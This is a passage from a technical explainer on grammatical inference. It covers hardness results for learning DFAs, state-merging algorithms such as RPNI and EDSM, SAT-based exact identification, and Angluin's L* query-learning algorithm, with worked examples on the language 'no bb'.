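This relaxes Gold's requirement by letting the learner be wrong on strings that rarely occur, but it also requires the learner to succeed with limited data and computation. Learning is proper if the hypothesis must belong to the same class as the target. Improper learning allows any hypothesis that can label a string in polynomial time, including a neural network.

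The difficulty lies in the computation rather than the amount of data needed. Suppose the target is a DFA with twenty states over {a, b}. There are roughly 10⁵⁸ such DFAs, and each one with an error of 1% or more fits m independent examples with probability at most 0.99ᵐ. The probability that any of these inaccurate DFAs fits 14,000 examples is therefore at most 10⁵⁸ × 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, or roughly one in a thousand, so a twenty-state DFA that fits them all almost certainly has an error below 1%. A learner with unlimited computing time could search for one. The remaining question is whether an efficient learner can find one without that search.

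The same counting argument allows larger hypotheses, as long as they compress the data. A theorem by Blumer and colleagues from 1987, known as Occam's razor, says that an efficient algorithm is a PAC learner if it always returns a consistent hypothesis whose size is at most

optᵅ × mᵝ,

for some constants α ≥ 1 and β < 1, where m is the number of examples. The hypothesis may grow with the sample, but it must grow more slowly.

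Pitt and Warmuth's theorem does not rule out such an algorithm. It excludes only guarantees of the form optᵅ, and their extension to guarantees that also depend on the sample covers only small β (below 1/14 when α = 1). A learner that found much larger but still compressed automata could satisfy Occam's razor without contradicting either result. Chalermsook and colleagues closed this gap for proper learning, settling a question that had been open for 25 years. If opt is at most nᵋ, a guarantee of optᵅ × nᵝ with β < 1 gives fewer than n¹⁻ᵋ states once ε is small enough, so the algorithm would distinguish the two kinds of sample in their theorem. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had already shown that properly learning DFAs is equivalent to having a compression algorithm of this kind. So no efficient algorithm can properly PAC-learn DFAs unless NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that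 randomised polynomial-time algorithms solve with errors on only one side.

An improper learner, which need not output a small automaton, can sometimes predict the labels of new strings efficiently even when finding a small automaton for the sample is NP-hard. For example, the DFAs in Pitt and Warmuth's hardness proof depend only on how often each symbol occurs, not on the order of the symbols, and Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth had already shown that an efficient learner can predict such languages.

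### The argument from cryptography

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) uses functions designed to be hard to infer from examples to show that DFAs are hard to learn in any form. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of a private key can decrypt it efficiently. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt messages of her choice and collect as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. These pairs are examples of the decryption function, so if she could learn the function from them, she could read other people's messages.

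In the RSA system, the public key consists of a number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. A message x, which is a number below N, has the ciphertext

y = xᵉ mod N,

the remainder when N divides xᵉ. The owner knows the primes and can compute a private exponent d for which yᵈ mod N = x. With the toy values N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 4 has the ciphertext 64 mod 33 = 31, and 31⁷ mod 33 is 4 again. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers x from y, N and e.

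Kearns and Valiant turn decryption into a problem of accepting or rejecting strings by labelling each ciphertext with the last bit of its message, which shows whether the message is odd or even. Predicting this bit is as hard as recovering the whole message. Alexi and colleagues proved in 1988 that any efficient method of guessing the bit with a probability above one half, even by a margin of only one over a polynomial, could be used to recover whole messages efficiently.

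The next step is to make decryption simple enough for a small automaton. Computing yᵈ normally takes a long series of multiplications, each depending on the one before. Kearns and Valiant shorten the work by including the repeated squares of y in every example:

y, y², y⁴, y⁸, …, all mod N.

The owner of the key then only has to multiply the powers whose exponents add up to the secret exponent. In the toy case that exponent is 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, so the message is 31 × 4 × 16 mod 33 = 4. The extra powers don't help the eavesdropper, who could have computed them herself. Given these powers, a Boolean formula of polynomial size (an expression built from input bits with "and", "or" and "not") can compute the last bit of the message if the secret exponent is built into it.

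A small DFA can't always evaluate a small formula by reading its input once, because it may need to remember too much. For example, suppose the input is 1,024 data bits followed by a ten-bit address, and the DFA should accept if the data bit at that address is 1. Any two different data blocks differ at some address, so the DFA needs a separate state for each block, or at least 2¹⁰²⁴ states. If the whole string is given twice in a row, about 3,000 states are enough, because the DFA can count past the data, read the address, and then count to the right bit in the second copy.

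A DFA can evaluate any Boolean formula if it reads enough copies of the input. To evaluate "A and B", a machine can check A first and skip B if A is false, and "or" allows a similar shortcut. A formula in which input bits occur s times therefore becomes a series of at most s single-bit tests, where each result determines the next test. A DFA that receives s copies of an n-bit input can do one test per copy. About 2sn states are enough to track the next test, the position in the current copy, and whether the test for that copy is finished. Pitt and Warmuth had already proved in 1988 that an efficient learner for DFAs would yield one for Boolean formulas, and Kearns and Valiant rely on that result.

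Suppose an efficient PAC learner for DFAs exists. The eavesdropper picks random messages, encrypts them, appends the repeated squares of each ciphertext, writes each string out s times, and labels it with the last bit of the message. Some DFA of polynomial size fits these labels, but it contains the private key, so she doesn't know which one it is. Strings whose copies differ never occur, so the DFA's behaviour on them doesn't matter. The learner returns a hypothesis that predicts the last bit for new ciphertexts, and by the theorem of Alexi and colleagues this breaks RSA.

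If RSA is secure, no efficient procedure can learn every DFA from random examples, even if its hypothesis doesn't have to be an automaton. Training a recurrent network on the examples therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Asking for less accuracy doesn't help either, since Kearns and Valiant show that no efficient procedure can guarantee an error even slightly below one half. They give similar proofs based on two other problems, factoring certain products of two primes and recognising squares modulo such a product, and the result holds if any one of the three problems is hard.

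These assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP, and standard methods probably can't prove hardness from P ≠ NP alone. Chalermsook and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that many standard kinds of reduction from NP-hard problems can't show that improper learning is hard unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, collapses. Few complexity theorists expect that. In 2014, Daniely and colleagues provided some independent support for the conclusion by deriving a similar result from an assumption about problems that are hard on average rather than from cryptography.

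### Hard in the worst case

These are all worst-case results. If the assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm succeeds on every sample, or for every DFA and every distribution, but a typical automaton may still be easy to learn. The hard DFAs in Kearns and Valiant's proof have a secret key built into their transitions, and the examples are ciphertexts, each repeated many times, unlike the data a learner would get from a file parser or a network trained on "no bb". The proof also applies only when the learner is limited to random examples. Kearns and Valiant point out that DFAs become efficiently learnable once the learner can also request the labels of strings it chooses, as a later section explains.

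Learning can be hard even when the examples come from a simple distribution. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (Attias, Reyzin and colleagues, 2025) considers targets that have a short regular expression, a formula that builds a language from symbols by choice, concatenation and repetition. It proves that PAC learning these targets is hard even if all binary strings of a given length are equally likely. When the distribution is arbitrary, learning is hard even if the learner may choose strings to be labelled. Regular expressions and DFAs describe the same languages, but the smallest DFA for a language can be exponentially larger than its shortest expression. A learner that is efficient relative to the size of the DFA may therefore take exponential time relative to the size of the expression. Attias and colleagues stress that their results do not follow from the older ones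 for DFAs.

In the online notebook *Grammatical Inference* (2001), the statistician Cosma Shalizi suspects, but is not sure, that the cryptographic result doesn't apply to someone who watches one fixed automaton run indefinitely. Each new observation continues the same path, whereas the proof needs separate, freshly encrypted examples. The theorem by Dumitru and colleagues about single strings doesn't resolve this question, because it concerns the smallest machine for a finite record, while Shalizi wants good predictions as the record grows.

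## How do algorithms infer automata from a fixed sample in practice?

Most practical algorithms find a small automaton that fits the sample, but don't guarantee that it is the smallest. They start from the prefix tree acceptor and shrink it by merging states, an idea that goes back to Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's work on complete samples. Other methods use a general-purpose solver to find an automaton that is guaranteed to be the smallest, but they work only for small targets.

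### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Suppose a learner of the language "no bb" has five labelled strings, with ε, b, ab and bab accepted and bb rejected. The prefix tree acceptor for the accepted strings has six states, one for each prefix (ε, a, b, ab, ba and bab). Missing transitions lead to the dead state.

Merging two states is a guess that the prefixes that lead to them are equivalent. The combined state keeps all transitions into and out of both, and it is accepting if either of them was. If both had a transition on the same symbol, the combined state now has two, and the machine is no longer deterministic. The algorithm therefore merges the targets of those transitions too, and repeats this until every state has at most one transition per symbol. Researchers call this step folding.

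A merge never removes a string from the machine's language, but it may add some. If the machine then accepts a string marked as rejected in the sample, the algorithm undoes the merge.

The order of merges matters, since one merge can rule out another. The best-known algorithm with a fixed strategy is RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992. Björklund and colleagues describe it with three colours. Red states are kept separate from each other, and at first only the start state is red. Blue states are the non-red states one transition away from a red state, and the rest are white. The algorithm picks a blue state and tries to merge it with each red state in turn. If every attempt fails, the blue state becomes red. The algorithm stops when no blue states remain.

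### RPNI on "no bb"

With the five strings above, and taking shorter prefixes first, RPNI tries three merges:

| Merge | Folding | Does the machine accept bb? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a with ε | ab joins b | no | keep the merge |
| b with ε | ba and bab join ε | yes | undo it and colour b red |
| ba with ε | bab joins b | no | keep the merge |

The first merge turns the transition on a from the start state into a loop. Both ε and a had a transition on b, so folding combines b with ab. The second merge adds a loop on b and leaves a single state that accepts everything, including bb, so the algorithm undoes it. State b is then red and its successor ba is blue. The third merge sends the transition on a from b back to the start state.

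The two remaining states form the minimal "no bb" machine. The start state loops on a and moves to state b on b. State b returns to the start on a but has no transition on b, so a second b in a row leads to the dead state.

Without bb in the sample, no merge can fail, so the second merge succeeds and RPNI returns the one-state automaton that accepts every string. Without bab, the tree contains neither ba nor bab. The first two steps go as before, after which no blue state is left, so the state b never gets a transition on a. The automaton accepts only strings in which nothing follows a b, so it wrongly rejects ba. Leaving out ε or ab also gives a wrong automaton. Only b can safely be left out, because folding makes its state accepting anyway.

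### Characteristic samples

The five strings are a characteristic sample for RPNI, so adding correctly labelled examples cannot change the language it finds. The first and third merges combine prefixes that really are equivalent, and no correctly labelled string can contradict such a merge. The second merge fails in any larger sample that includes these five strings, because it still contains bb.

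Every regular language has a characteristic sample of moderate size for RPNI. To build one, take the shortest string that leads to each state of the minimal DFA, together with all extensions of these strings by one symbol. The sample needs two things:

- for each of these prefixes, the prefix itself if the language contains it, and otherwise some accepted continuation if there is one;
- for each shortest string and each other prefix on the list that leads to a different state, the two strings formed by appending a distinguishing suffix.

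For a target with twenty states over {a, b}, this comes to fewer than 1,700 strings of at most 39 symbols. The complete sample considered earlier needed about 550 billion strings.

In 1997 Colin de la Higuera studied characteristic samples of polynomial size as a standard for efficient learning. In Björklund and colleagues' version, the learner must always return an automaton consistent with the sample, in time polynomial in the sample's total length, and every target must have a characteristic sample whose size is polynomial in the size of its smallest automaton. RPNI and an algorithm that Gold published in 1978 both meet these conditions. When the sample lacks information that Gold's algorithm needs, it returns the prefix tree acceptor. RPNI generalises even from an incomplete sample, though it may do so wrongly.

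This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of finding the smallest consistent DFA, because RPNI guarantees a minimal result only for samples that contain a characteristic sample. On other samples, such as those built from graphs in the previous section, it can return a larger DFA. For example, a graph with four vertices and edges from v₁ to v₃, from v₃ to v₄ and from v₂ to v₄ can be coloured with two colours, so its sample has a consistent DFA with three states. Any such colouring gives v₁ and v₂ different colours, but no string in the sample separates them directly, so RPNI merges them at the first opportunity and ends with four states, counting the dead state.

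### Merging where the evidence is strongest

With a sparse sample, wrong merges often go undetected, and each one constrains later merges. *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998) describes Rodney Price's remedy, evidence-driven state merging (EDSM). It compares the possible merges and carries out the one that has passed the most tests.

EDSM starts from a tree that also contains the rejected strings, so each state has the label "accept", the label "reject" or no label. To score a merge, the algorithm finds which states the merge and its folding would combine. Each group of combined states with at least one labelled state adds the number of its labelled states minus one to the score, since there is no earlier label to compare the first one with. If any group contains both labels, the score is minus infinity.

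In the running example, the tree has a seventh state, bb, labelled "reject". The states b and bb can't merge with any red state, so both become red. That leaves a and ba. Merging a with ε puts ab and b into one group, where their labels agree, so the score is 1. Merging a with bb causes no conflict, but it puts no two labelled states in the same group, so the score is 0. EDSM chooses the merge with ε, which is correct.

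Price estimated how many agreeing labels make a merge trustworthy. If each comparison of labels independently has an even chance of exposing a wrong merge, a merge that passes t comparisons is valid with probability about 1 − 2⁻ᵗ. An algorithm that works with red and blue states makes at most 65 merges to build a 64-state automaton over two symbols, so if each merge passes ten comparisons, the probability that all of them are right is at least 0.93. The independence assumption is crude, but the estimate predicted fairly well which of the competition problems described below EDSM would solve.

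Small choices of strategy can greatly affect accuracy. A good rule, due to Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack, is to colour a blue state red as soon as it can't merge with any red state, and to merge only when every blue state can merge with some red state. By then there are many candidate merges, and one of them is likely to have a high score. On 100 random problems with targets of about 64 states, this rule gave a median error of 0.4%, compared with 39% when the priorities were reversed.

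### The Abbadingo competition

Abbadingo One was an internet competition that ran from March to November 1997. Its organisers, Kevin Lang and Barak Pearlmutter, generated random target DFAs over two symbols, with nominal sizes of 64, 128, 256 and 512 states. They drew the training strings at random from all strings up to a maximum length, which ranged from 15 symbols for the smallest targets to 21 for the largest. To solve a problem, contestants had to label 1,800 further strings with at least 99% accuracy. The server reported only whether a solution had reached this threshold, so contestants couldn't improve it by repeatedly testing it.

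There were four practice problems, which Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm could already solve, and twelve official ones. The table gives the number of training strings for each official problem and the outcome.

| Nominal states | Densest sample | Medium sample | Sparsest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,478, solved | 2,499, solved | 1,521, solved |
| 128 | 10,723, solved | 7,553, solved | 4,382, unsolved |
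| 256 | 28,413, solved | 19,834, solved | 11,255, unsolved |
| 512 | 87,500, solved | 60,000, solved | 32,500, unsolved |

Juillé solved the first four problems with a beam search, which needed too much computation for larger targets. EDSM then solved the remaining dense and medium problems. According to Abbadingo One's *data sets* page, the largest target learned from a medium sample had 506 states. Its 60,000 training strings were about 1.4% of all strings up to the maximum length. Juillé later solved the smallest of the sparse problems by adding a search over EDSM's first few merges, and he and Price shared the victory.

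Lang and colleagues later ran EDSM on 100 new random problems of each kind and found a sharp threshold in the number of training strings needed. For targets with 512 states, the median error was below 0.05% with 60,000 strings but about 50%, no better than guessing, with 32,500. Their counting argument suggests that at least 5,862 labels are needed to identify one automaton of that size. The sparse samples may therefore contain enough information to determine the target, in which case the difficulty is in searching for it.

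Near the threshold, luck plays a large part. In a test on 1,000 problems, each with 2,000 training strings and about 64 states, Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm solved 26. EDSM restricted to merges between red and blue states solved 311, and a slower version that considers merges between any two states solved 379. Running both versions of EDSM and keeping the smaller automaton solved 423, because the two often failed on different problems. In *Learning DFAs by Evolving Short Sequences of Merges*, Guillaumier and Abela (2021) studied thousands of random problems to learn when merging succeeds. Their method uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for a good short sequence of merges.

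These results show that typical random automata are much easier to learn than the worst cases, but they don't show how merging performs on other kinds of automata or samples. Soubki and Heinz (2023) tested RPNI, EDSM and ALERGIA, a related algorithm for probabilistic automata, on MLRegTest, a benchmark of regular languages. The algorithms did worse than Soubki and Heinz had expected from the theory. They draw attention to the length of the benchmark's shortest training strings. Length could well matter, since the characteristic samples constructed above consist of short strings, such as ε and bb for "no bb".

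### Exact search with a SAT solver

A SAT solver looks for truth values that make a Boolean formula true, or proves that none exist. The problem is NP-complete, but modern solvers handle many large formulas quickly. In 2010, Heule and Verwer, in *Exact DFA Identification Using SAT Solvers*, translated the question whether a consistent DFA with k states exists into such a formula. They start from the tree of all accepted and rejected strings and use three kinds of variables:

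- x(v, i) is true if prefix v leads to state i;
- y(a, i, j) is true if symbol a leads from state i to state j;
- z(i) is true if state i is accepting.

The formula requires every prefix to lead to some state. If x(v, i) is true, then z(i) must be true when v is an accepted string and false when v is a rejected string. If v leads to state i and va leads to state j, then y(a, i, j) must be true. For each symbol a and state i, y(a, i, j) may be true for at most one j, which makes the automaton deterministic. For the five strings in the running example and k = 3, the formula has 42 variables. Heule and Verwer's formula grows in proportion to the size of the tree. An earlier translation produced a formula that grew with the square of that size, because it had no y variables and had to compare pairs of prefixes.

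The search begins with a small k and raises it until the formula is satisfiable, by which point the solver has proved that no smaller automaton fits. These proofs are slow because the states can be numbered in any order. If no DFA with k states fits, the solver may have to rule out the same arrangement under all k! numberings, which is more than three million for k = 10. Heule and Verwer reduce this repetition by finding prefixes that must all lead to different states, such as ε, b and bb in the example, and fixing their states in advance. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016) instead numbers the states by a breadth-first search, a restriction that cannot be combined with Heule and Verwer's.

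The five strings are a characteristic sample for RPNI but not for an exact solver, because they also fit another three-state machine. In that machine, *a* leads from the start state to a rejecting state, and *b* leads from there back to the start. A solver could return this machine, which wrongly rejects the string *a*.

Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024) reduce the work in *DFAMiner* by merging all identical subtrees before building the formula. In one of their applications, this shrank a tree with more than 20 million states to 2,533. They also compared their tool with two others on random targets over two symbols, giving each tool 50 training strings per target state and a 20-minute limit. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems that each tool solved.

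| Target states | DFA-Inductor | DFA-Identify | DFAMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| 13 | 74 | 82 | 99 |
| 14 | 19 | 23 | 76 |
| 15 | 6 | 1 | 37 |
| 16 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

DFAMiner was about three times as fast as its competitors, but on these problems the extra speed let it handle automata only one or two states larger. The densest official Abbadingo sample for 64-state targets had a similar number of strings per state, and EDSM usually learned such targets almost perfectly. However, the exact tools spend much of their time proving that their automaton is the smallest, which EDSM doesn't have to do.

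Heule and Verwer combine the two approaches for very hard problems. They use EDSM for the first merges, then use the solver to complete the automaton with as few additional states as possible. The result is the smallest only among automata that keep those first merges.

### Wrong labels

So far every label has been correct, but a single wrong one can make the result much worse. Suppose the running example also contains aa, mislabelled as rejected. RPNI can then no longer merge a with ε, because a loop on a would accept aa. It keeps a as a separate state, and after two more merges it returns an automaton that rejects the string a and accepts abb, which contains "bb". Exact search has the same weakness because it must fit the wrong labels too, which usually takes many extra states. *BFS-based SBPs for DFA Identification* (2015) extends Heule and Verwer's translation to noisy data.

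Umili and Capobianco (2024), in *DeepDFA*, avoid the requirement of perfect consistency by training the automaton like a neural network. Instead of a current state, their model keeps a list h of probabilities, one for each possible state. Every symbol a has a matrix T(a) whose rows contain the probabilities of moving from one state to each of the others. Reading a replaces h with

h × T(a),

and a further list of numbers gives the probability that each state is accepting. All these quantities vary smoothly with the model's parameters, so gradient descent can adjust them to fit the labels. A wrong label then makes the fit slightly worse instead of ruling out a hypothesis.

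The trained model can be turned into a DFA only if each row has nearly all its probability on one next state. The rows come from a softmax function, which makes each entry proportional to exp(θ/τ), where θ is a trainable parameter and τ is the temperature. If a row has the parameters 2, 1 and 0, its entries are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the first entry is about 0.99995. The temperature starts at 1 and falls by 0.1% after each pass through the data. After training, the user reads off the DFA and minimises it with a standard algorithm. The user has to choose a maximum number of states before training, and it should be well above the number in the target DFA.

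Umili and Capobianco compared DeepDFA with the exact tool DFA-Inductor on the seven Tomita grammars. With correct labels, both found automata of the right size that made no errors on the test strings. With 1% of the labels flipped, DeepDFA's results stayed the same, but DFA-Inductor ran out of memory on five grammars. For the other two, whose minimal DFAs have two and three states, it returned automata with twelve and ten states, respectively.

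They also tested random DFAs generated with 10, 20 and 30 states. With correct labels, DFA-Inductor had 100% accuracy up to 20 states and ran out of memory at 30. DeepDFA's average accuracy over the best five of ten runs was at least 99.9% at every size. With 1% label noise and all ten runs included, its average accuracy ranged from 93.6% to 99.6%. Some of the automata it learned were also too large, averaging 55 states for targets with 30 states and three symbols.

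The experiments support DeepDFA's advantage over an exact solver when labels are noisy. They are weaker evidence that it scales better than older methods, because Umili and Capobianco didn't test any state-merging algorithm. One such algorithm, EDSM, had learned automata with about 500 states in 1997, although from correct labels. Gradient descent also lacks RPNI's guarantee that some set of examples will always produce the right automaton.

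State merging can also tolerate noise if the test for accepting a merge is less strict. von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, give an example in which the user estimates how often labels are wrong. For each possible merge, the program counts the observations that disagree with the majority in their new state. It then calculates the probability of seeing at least that many disagreements if all of them were labelling errors, and rejects the merge if that probability is too low.

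### One algorithm with many settings

Von Berg and Aichernig build this noise-tolerant learner and others from a single program, a general version of merging with red and blue states. They added it in 2025 to AALpy, an open-source Python library that had concentrated on active learning. The user chooses whether outputs belong to states or to transitions, and whether the machine is deterministic, nondeterministic or probabilistic. The user can also supply a test of whether two states are compatible and a function that scores merges.

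In this program, RPNI is deterministic merging without a score, and EDSM adds only a short scoring function. States of a probabilistic machine need not behave identically in the data to be merged, so IOAlergia tests statistically whether their outputs have similar frequencies instead of searching for conflicting labels. The program stores how often each transition occurred, so all these methods can use the same tree of observations.

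This generality makes AALpy somewhat slower. On the Abbadingo data, its version of RPNI took about seven times as long as the one in LearnLib, a Java library. It still learned DFAs with more than a thousand states from several hundred thousand strings in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. A similar tool in C++, *FlexFringe* (2022), merges states quickly by keeping both in memory and adding a pointer from one to the other. Any later step that reaches the first state follows the pointer to the second.

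Users can also add what they know about a system. Von Berg and Aichernig's example is a car alarm that sometimes fails to register a closing door. Each lock or door signal toggles the lock or the door, so whether the car is locked and whether it is open can be worked out from the number of each signal. The algorithm should never merge two states that differ in either. Given 200 random recordings, IOAlergia alone merged too many states, and its model didn't reflect whether the car was locked or open. With the extra rule, it made only one mistake, merging the faulty armed state with the corresponding state in which the alarm works.

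## How do queries make exact learning efficient?

RPNI finds the right automaton if its sample contains the right strings, but it cannot ask for a missing string. Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, showed that a learner that chooses its own strings can identify every regular language exactly and efficiently, provided that someone also tells it when a guess is wrong. Researchers still adapt her algorithm, L*, to new uses. For example, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, use a version of it to extract robot task plans from demonstrations.

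### Membership and equivalence queries

The learner knows the alphabet and can ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, it picks a string and learns whether the target accepts it. In an equivalence query, it proposes a DFA. If the DFA accepts exactly the target language, the answer is yes and the learner stops. Otherwise the answer is a counterexample, a string that either the DFA or the target accepts and the other rejects. Angluin calls a source that answers both kinds of question correctly a minimally adequate teacher. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) makes explicit that the teacher may return any counterexample, so the learner must succeed even if the teacher always picks the least helpful one.

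Unlike Gold's learner, this one knows when it has finished, because the teacher has confirmed its last hypothesis.

Björklund and colleagues ask why a teacher who can answer equivalence queries, and so seems to know the language already, doesn't just hand over the automaton. Part of their answer is that some practical settings come close to the model. For example, running a compiled parser answers a membership query, even if nobody has an automaton for the parser. Equivalence queries are harder to answer in practice, as the next section discusses. This section assumes that the answers are correct.

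### The observation table

L* stores the answers to its membership queries in an observation table. Each row corresponds to a prefix and each column to a suffix, and the cell where they meet records whether the target accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. The upper part of the table contains prefixes that may represent states. The lower part contains every extension of an upper prefix by one symbol, unless that extension is already in the upper part. The table starts with ε as its only upper prefix and its only suffix.

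Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because some suffix in the table distinguishes them. If their rows are the same, L* provisionally treats them as equivalent. Before it can build a DFA on that basis, the table must have two properties:

- It is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. If the row of some lower prefix doesn't, a transition leads to a state that the upper part lacks. L* then moves that prefix to the upper part and adds its extensions below.
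- It is consistent if, whenever two upper prefixes have the same row, their extensions by the same symbol also have the same row. If the extensions by a symbol x differ in the column for a suffix e, then xe distinguishes the two original prefixes. L* then adds xe as a new column.

When the table is closed and consistent, L* builds a DFA from it. The states are the different rows of the upper part, and the row of ε is the start state. A state is accepting if its entry in the column for ε is "accept". From the row of a prefix s, the symbol x leads to the row of sx. Closedness guarantees that the row of sx is one of the states, and consistency guarantees that prefixes with the same row lead to the same state on x.

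L* then proposes this DFA in an equivalence query. If it receives a counterexample, it adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part, fills in the new cells with membership queries, and repairs the table again.

### A run on "no bb"

Suppose the target is "no bb" and the teacher answers the first equivalence query with the shortest counterexample.

| Upper prefixes | Suffixes | New strings accepted | New strings rejected | Outcome |
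|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | ε, a, b | none | closed and consistent |
| ε, b, bb | ε | ba | bb, bba, bbb | closed but not consistent |
| ε, b, bb | ε, b | ab, bab | bbab, bbbb | closed and consistent |

In the first line, all three rows contain only "accept", so the hypothesis has one state and accepts every string. The teacher returns bb. L* adds b and bb to the upper part, which gives the second line.

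The prefixes ε and b now have the same row, since the target accepts both. Appending b to each gives b and bb, which have different rows, so the table is not consistent and L* adds the suffix b as a column. The three upper prefixes now have different rows, and each lower prefix (a, ba, bba and bbb) has the same row as one of them. The resulting DFA has the states start, after-b and dead, and the teacher confirms it. L* has used eleven membership queries and two equivalence queries.

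The finished table contains the same eleven verdicts that the opening section used to reconstruct the "no bb" machine. These verdicts cover all five strings in the characteristic sample for RPNI, so RPNI would also have learned the language from them. But someone had to know the language already to choose that sample, whereas L* found its strings through queries.

Only the confirmed hypothesis is guaranteed to be correct, and earlier ones can be poor. Silva's *Coalgebraic learning* runs L* on the language that contains only aa and bb, whose minimal DFA has five states. The first hypothesis rejects everything. After the counterexample aa, the second accepts aa, but also baa, bbaa and infinitely many other strings outside the language. It still rejects bb, which is the next counterexample. The third hypothesis has four states and wrongly accepts abaa, because it merges the dead state with the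 start state.

### Why L* always finishes

No hypothesis can have more states than the minimal DFA. Prefixes with different rows lead to different states of the minimal DFA, so if it has n states, the table can have at most n different rows, however many prefixes it contains.

Each counterexample also adds at least one state. To see why, let w be a counterexample, and suppose that adding w and its prefixes gave the upper part no new row and left the table consistent. We can then follow the old hypothesis as it reads w:

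1. It begins in the state given by the row of ε.
2. If, after some number of symbols, its state is the row of the part of w read so far, then by consistency the same is true after one more symbol.
3. At the end of w, its state is therefore the row of w itself.

Suppose the upper part had gained no new row and the table were still consistent. The hypothesis would then accept w exactly if the entry for w in the column for ε is "accept". That entry records whether the target accepts w, so the hypothesis would be right about w, and w would not be a counterexample. Therefore the upper part has gained a new row or the table is no longer consistent. A new row adds a state. Repairing an inconsistency also increases the number of states, because it adds a suffix that gives different rows to two prefixes that used to share one.

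The first hypothesis has at least one state, and no hypothesis has more than n. L* therefore receives at most n − 1 counterexamples and makes at most n equivalence queries. The last hypothesis is correct because the teacher has confirmed it, and it is minimal because it has at most n states.

Angluin also proved that any DFA that fits the table but accepts a different language has more states than the hypothesis. Each hypothesis is therefore a smallest DFA for the labels in the table. Finding such a DFA is NP-hard for arbitrary samples, but the hard samples lack labels for some combinations of prefix and suffix. L* uses membership queries to get the label of every combination in its table.

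### How many queries L* needs

The number of membership queries is at most the number of cells in the final table. Suppose the alphabet has k symbols, the minimal DFA has n states, and the longest counterexample has m symbols.

There are at most n suffixes, because L* starts with one and each new suffix increases the number of different rows. The upper part contains ε, at most n − 1 prefixes that L* moved there to close the table, and at most m prefixes from each of at most n − 1 counterexamples. That makes at most n + m(n − 1). Every prefix in the table except ε extends an upper prefix by one symbol, so the whole table has at most 1 + k(n + m(n − 1)) rows. The number of membership queries is therefore at most

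n × (1 + k(n + m(n − 1))),

which is of order kmn².

For "no bb" with the counterexample bb, the formula gives an upper bound of 45 queries, and L* used eleven. For a target with twenty states over {a, b}, the shortest counterexample has at most 38 symbols, so a teacher who always returns it keeps the number of membership queries below 30,000, a tiny fraction of the strings in a complete sample.

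Björklund and colleagues give the running time as O(km²n² + kmn³). This is the number of queries multiplied by the length of the longest string in the table, which is O(m + n).

Asking many queries at once helps only so much, because later queries depend on earlier answers. Balcázar, Díaz and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of processors working in parallel can't identify DFAs in time that grows more slowly than n/log n.

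### Membership queries alone

A lock automaton accepts a single secret string of p bits and rejects everything else. It has p + 2 states, of which p + 1 form a chain that checks the bits one by one and the last is a dead state. A learner that knows the target is such a lock, but can only ask membership queries, tests one string at a time, and each "no" rules out only one of the 2ᵖ candidates. A teacher can keep answering "no" until one candidate is left, which takes 2ᵖ − 1 queries. For p = 40, this is about 1.1 trillion queries for an automaton with 42 states.

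Moore had shown that membership queries alone can never identify an automaton with certainty if the learner has no bound on the number of states. A bound makes identification possible, but the lock shows that it does not make it efficient. Angluin (1990) also makes this point in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*.

One equivalence query is enough to find the lock's secret string. If the learner proposes the automaton that rejects everything, the secret string is the only possible counterexample. L* does this whenever p is greater than 1. The target then rejects ε, 0 and 1, so the first hypothesis rejects everything.

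### Equivalence queries alone

With unlimited time, a learner could list all DFAs in order of size and propose each in turn until the teacher says yes. But Angluin (1990) proved that no method using only equivalence queries can identify all DFAs in polynomial time.

In her proof, every string in a target language consists of p blocks of 2p bits. The target has a secret position i between 1 and p for each block, and bit i of the block's first half must equal bit i of its second half. There are pᵖ ways to choose the positions, and each resulting language has a DFA with 3p² + 2 states.

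Two kinds of string let a teacher give uninformative answers. In a perfect copy, the second half of every block repeats the first half, so every target accepts the string. In a bad copy, the two halves of every block differ in more than a quarter of their positions. A target accepts a bad copy only if the halves agree at all of the target's secret positions, so at most a fraction (3/4)ᵖ of the targets accept it.

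If the learner's hypothesis rejects some perfect copy, the teacher returns that string as a counterexample. Every target accepts it, so the learner can't rule out any target.

If the hypothesis accepts all perfect copies and has only polynomially many states, it must also accept some bad copy once p is large enough. A block has 2ᵖ possible first halves, far more than the hypothesis has states, so the hypothesis must reach the same state after two halves x and y that differ in more than a quarter of their positions. Replacing the first half of the block xx with y therefore doesn't change the state reached at the end of the block. Making such a replacement in every block turns a perfect copy into a bad copy that the hypothesis also accepts. The teacher returns this bad copy as a string that the target rejects, which rules out only the few targets that accept it, at most about one in three trillion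 for p = 100.

Unlike the hardness results for learning from a given sample, this theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or on cryptography. It does assume that the learner can propose only DFAs. If the learner could propose any set of strings, it could always propose the majority vote, the set of strings that more than half of the remaining candidates accept. Every counterexample would then eliminate at least half of the candidates, and for p = 100 about 664 queries would be enough. But the majority vote has no small DFA. Angluin points out that the theorem also doesn't show that DFAs are hard to PAC-learn.

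All the targets in her proof are finite languages. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* shows that finite languages are central to this problem more generally, because learning a subfamily of the regular languages from equivalence queries reduces to learning its finite members.

### Searching a counterexample

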